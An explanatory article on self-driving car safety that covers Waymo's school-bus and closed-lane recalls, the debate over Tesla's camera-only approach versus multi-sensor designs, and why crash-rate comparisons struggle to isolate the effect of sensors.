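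The NTSB's preliminary findings indicate that a person gave the wrong answer to the car's request. It is unknown why the car made the request. Its software might have been uncertain about the bus, or Waymo might have programmed it to confirm every such stop. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. A planner trained on recordings of this street would therefore be trained on many examples of ordinary drivers wrongly passing the bus.

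On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Both statements can be true because police don't cite every violation. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

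### Closed lanes on the freeway

The construction-zone recall covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 entries into construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between cones marking a closed lane.

If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat the mistake until someone intervenes. The seven entries in the 18 May cluster therefore provide much less information than seven independent errors would. Because the cars share software, one good fix also corrects all of them.

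Waymo attributes the entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A failure of recognition could point to missing training data, but the filing does not show whether that was the cause. Waymo evidently had some examples of roadworks, because it had already searched 6.4 million miles of its logs for rare scenes, including roadworks. Closed freeway lanes might still be scarce among them, because most of its driving has been on city streets.

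The updated software reached every driverless vehicle by 29 June, and Waymo resumed freeway driving. In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The department said three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame and a fourth had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

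Days later Waymo filed its two latest recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Its vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. A second recall for a similar failure, less than five months after the first fix, suggests that the company had corrected particular situations without solving the general problem.

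### The case for cameras alone

Tesla's main argument is the size of its fleet. In a post that NHTSA quotes in its July letter, the company said that its cars around the world drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. It concluded that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare".

The first half of the argument, about scale, is strong. Tesla's fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million miles a day. At that rate, it would match Waymo's 271 million driverless miles in about 32 hours, and an event that happens once in a billion miles would occur somewhere in the fleet about every five days. No company could equip enough test cars with expensive sensors to approach that mileage.

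An event that a deployed vehicle encounters has to be recorded, found and labelled before it can be used in a dataset. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its own data and labels prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. A company that has trouble finding crashes in its records will probably have even more trouble finding near misses in fog.

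Even a million images washed out by the sun won't reveal a car hidden in the glare, but they could help train software to detect when a camera's view is obscured, which is the task of the Vision Failsafe. A large camera-only fleet should be able to collect many such images, and Tesla's answer to NHTSA's question about the number of fog, glare and dust examples would show how many it has collected.

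The second argument against lidar is cost. It mattered a great deal when a lidar like KITTI's cost $80,000, but prices have since fallen sharply. Even at an illustrative $500 per car, though, adding a lidar to 3.2 million cars would cost $1.6 billion. The same $500 would hardly matter for a robotaxi that earns fares all day, so Tesla and Waymo could make different choices about lidar at the same price.

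Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made a third argument in a post on X in August 2025, saying that lidar and radar reduce safety because the system has to decide which sensor to rely on when their readings conflict. The problem is real, since a failing sensor made some detectors perform worse on both Seeing Through Fog and K-Radar.

But better methods removed most or all of that harm in both cases by estimating how far to trust each sensor. Camera-only systems also have to resolve disagreements between sensors, since neighbouring cameras' views overlap. Musk's position seems less absolute in private. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) reports that he has acknowledged in messages that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, while maintaining that no satisfactory radar was available. That would make the choice to rely on cameras alone a judgement about the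 radars of the time, which newer ones could change.

### The case for several kinds of sensor

Waymo uses several types of sensors so that one can detect what another misses. It relied on this reasoning in its school bus filing, where it stressed that its full sensor suite was still working to avoid people. If a camera misses an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters and a radar once in 100, and their failures are independent, both miss it once in 100,000.

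Sensor failures are seldom independent, so the benefit of adding radar to a camera depends on how often the radar fails when the camera has already failed. If that happens one time in five, both miss the obstacle once in 5,000 encounters. This is 20 times as often as a calculation assuming independence predicts, but still one-fifth as often as the camera alone. Combining sensors helps most when they fail for different physical reasons. Radar complements a camera well in fog or glare, whereas snow can cover both a lidar and a camera.

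Lidar also has the advantage of measuring distance directly, whether to an overturned lorry or an ordinary car. This is especially useful for unfamiliar objects, which may have no typical size from which a camera-based system could estimate their distance. In its letter, which reflects this concern, NHTSA asks Tesla for the greatest distances at which its sensors can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for the accuracy with which they measure relative speed.

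The third argument for redundant sensors is darkness, and the Tempe crash partly supports it. At ten o'clock at night, radar and lidar detected the woman about six seconds before impact. But the crash also shows a weakness of relying on redundancy, because every sensor fed the same prediction software. Extra sensors can help when one sensor misses something, but they cannot correct software that misinterprets what all of them detect.

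Both sides' arguments depend on the conditions a car is meant to drive in and how it responds to poor visibility, as well as on its sensors. Musk has said that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which sets a much higher standard than that of a robotaxi service that suspends rides in bad weather. A camera-only car that reliably recognised fog and stopped could be safer than one with radar that continued at full speed.

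### Crash rates for Waymo and Tesla

Crash rates could, in principle, settle the dispute. The evidence for Waymo is fairly strong. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with human benchmarks for the same areas and found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse. Waymo's figures through June 2026 also show far fewer crashes than for human drivers.

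Those comparisons have limits even as evidence about Waymo. The company analyses its own data, chooses where and in what weather its cars drive, and maintains them well. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars with poor brakes, so a large advantage over it is valuable but doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with an alert driver in a new car. Many human crashes also go unreported, so researchers have to estimate how many to add to the human total.

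Crash rates also leave out many of the failures behind the recalls, such as Waymo's cars passing school buses and entering closed lanes without hitting anything.

The official figures for Tesla's robotaxis are too sparse to give a comparable rate. According to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026), NHTSA estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles, but fleet size alone doesn't show how many miles the cars have driven. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026) states that commercial service with the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals, began in Austin on 3 September 2026 with only a small number of vehicles. If 1,000 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would need more than seven years to reach the updated RAND minimum of 272 million miles.

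FSD has far more miles, but a person supervises it, so its crash rate measures the driver and the software together, including the times when the driver intervened to prevent a crash. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, the minimum needed to calculate a rate. The crash counts are uncertain too. NHTSA opened an audit (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025) after finding that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened.

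### Why crash rates can't isolate the sensors

Even with perfect reporting, a comparison of Waymo and Tesla would mix the effect of their sensors with the effects of other differences, including software, maps, training data, remote assistance, speeds, cities and rules for bad weather. A difference in exposure to bad weather could by itself make the result misleading.

Suppose two fleets are equally safe in any given conditions. Each has one crash per million miles in good visibility and ten in poor visibility. The first suspends service early and drives only 0.5% of its miles in poor visibility, while the second drives 5%. Their overall rates are

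0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 10 = 1.045

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45

crashes per million miles. The second fleet looks 39% worse, although its cars are just as good.

An overall crash rate can also hide a sensor's benefit. If the first fleet added radar and this halved its crashes in poor visibility, its overall rate would fall only from 1.045 to 1.020, or by 2.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 95% confidence level, researchers would need about 27,000 crashes in each of two fleets, one with radar and one without. At these rates, each fleet would have to drive about 26 billion miles.

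Researchers could learn more from far fewer miles by comparing only crashes in poor visibility, on the same roads and with the same software. Tesla may have data close to this, because its fleet included cars with and without radar while it was phasing out radar in 2021. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for any testing in reduced visibility from before or after that change, and for comparisons between versions of the system. Tesla's answer was due on 23 September.
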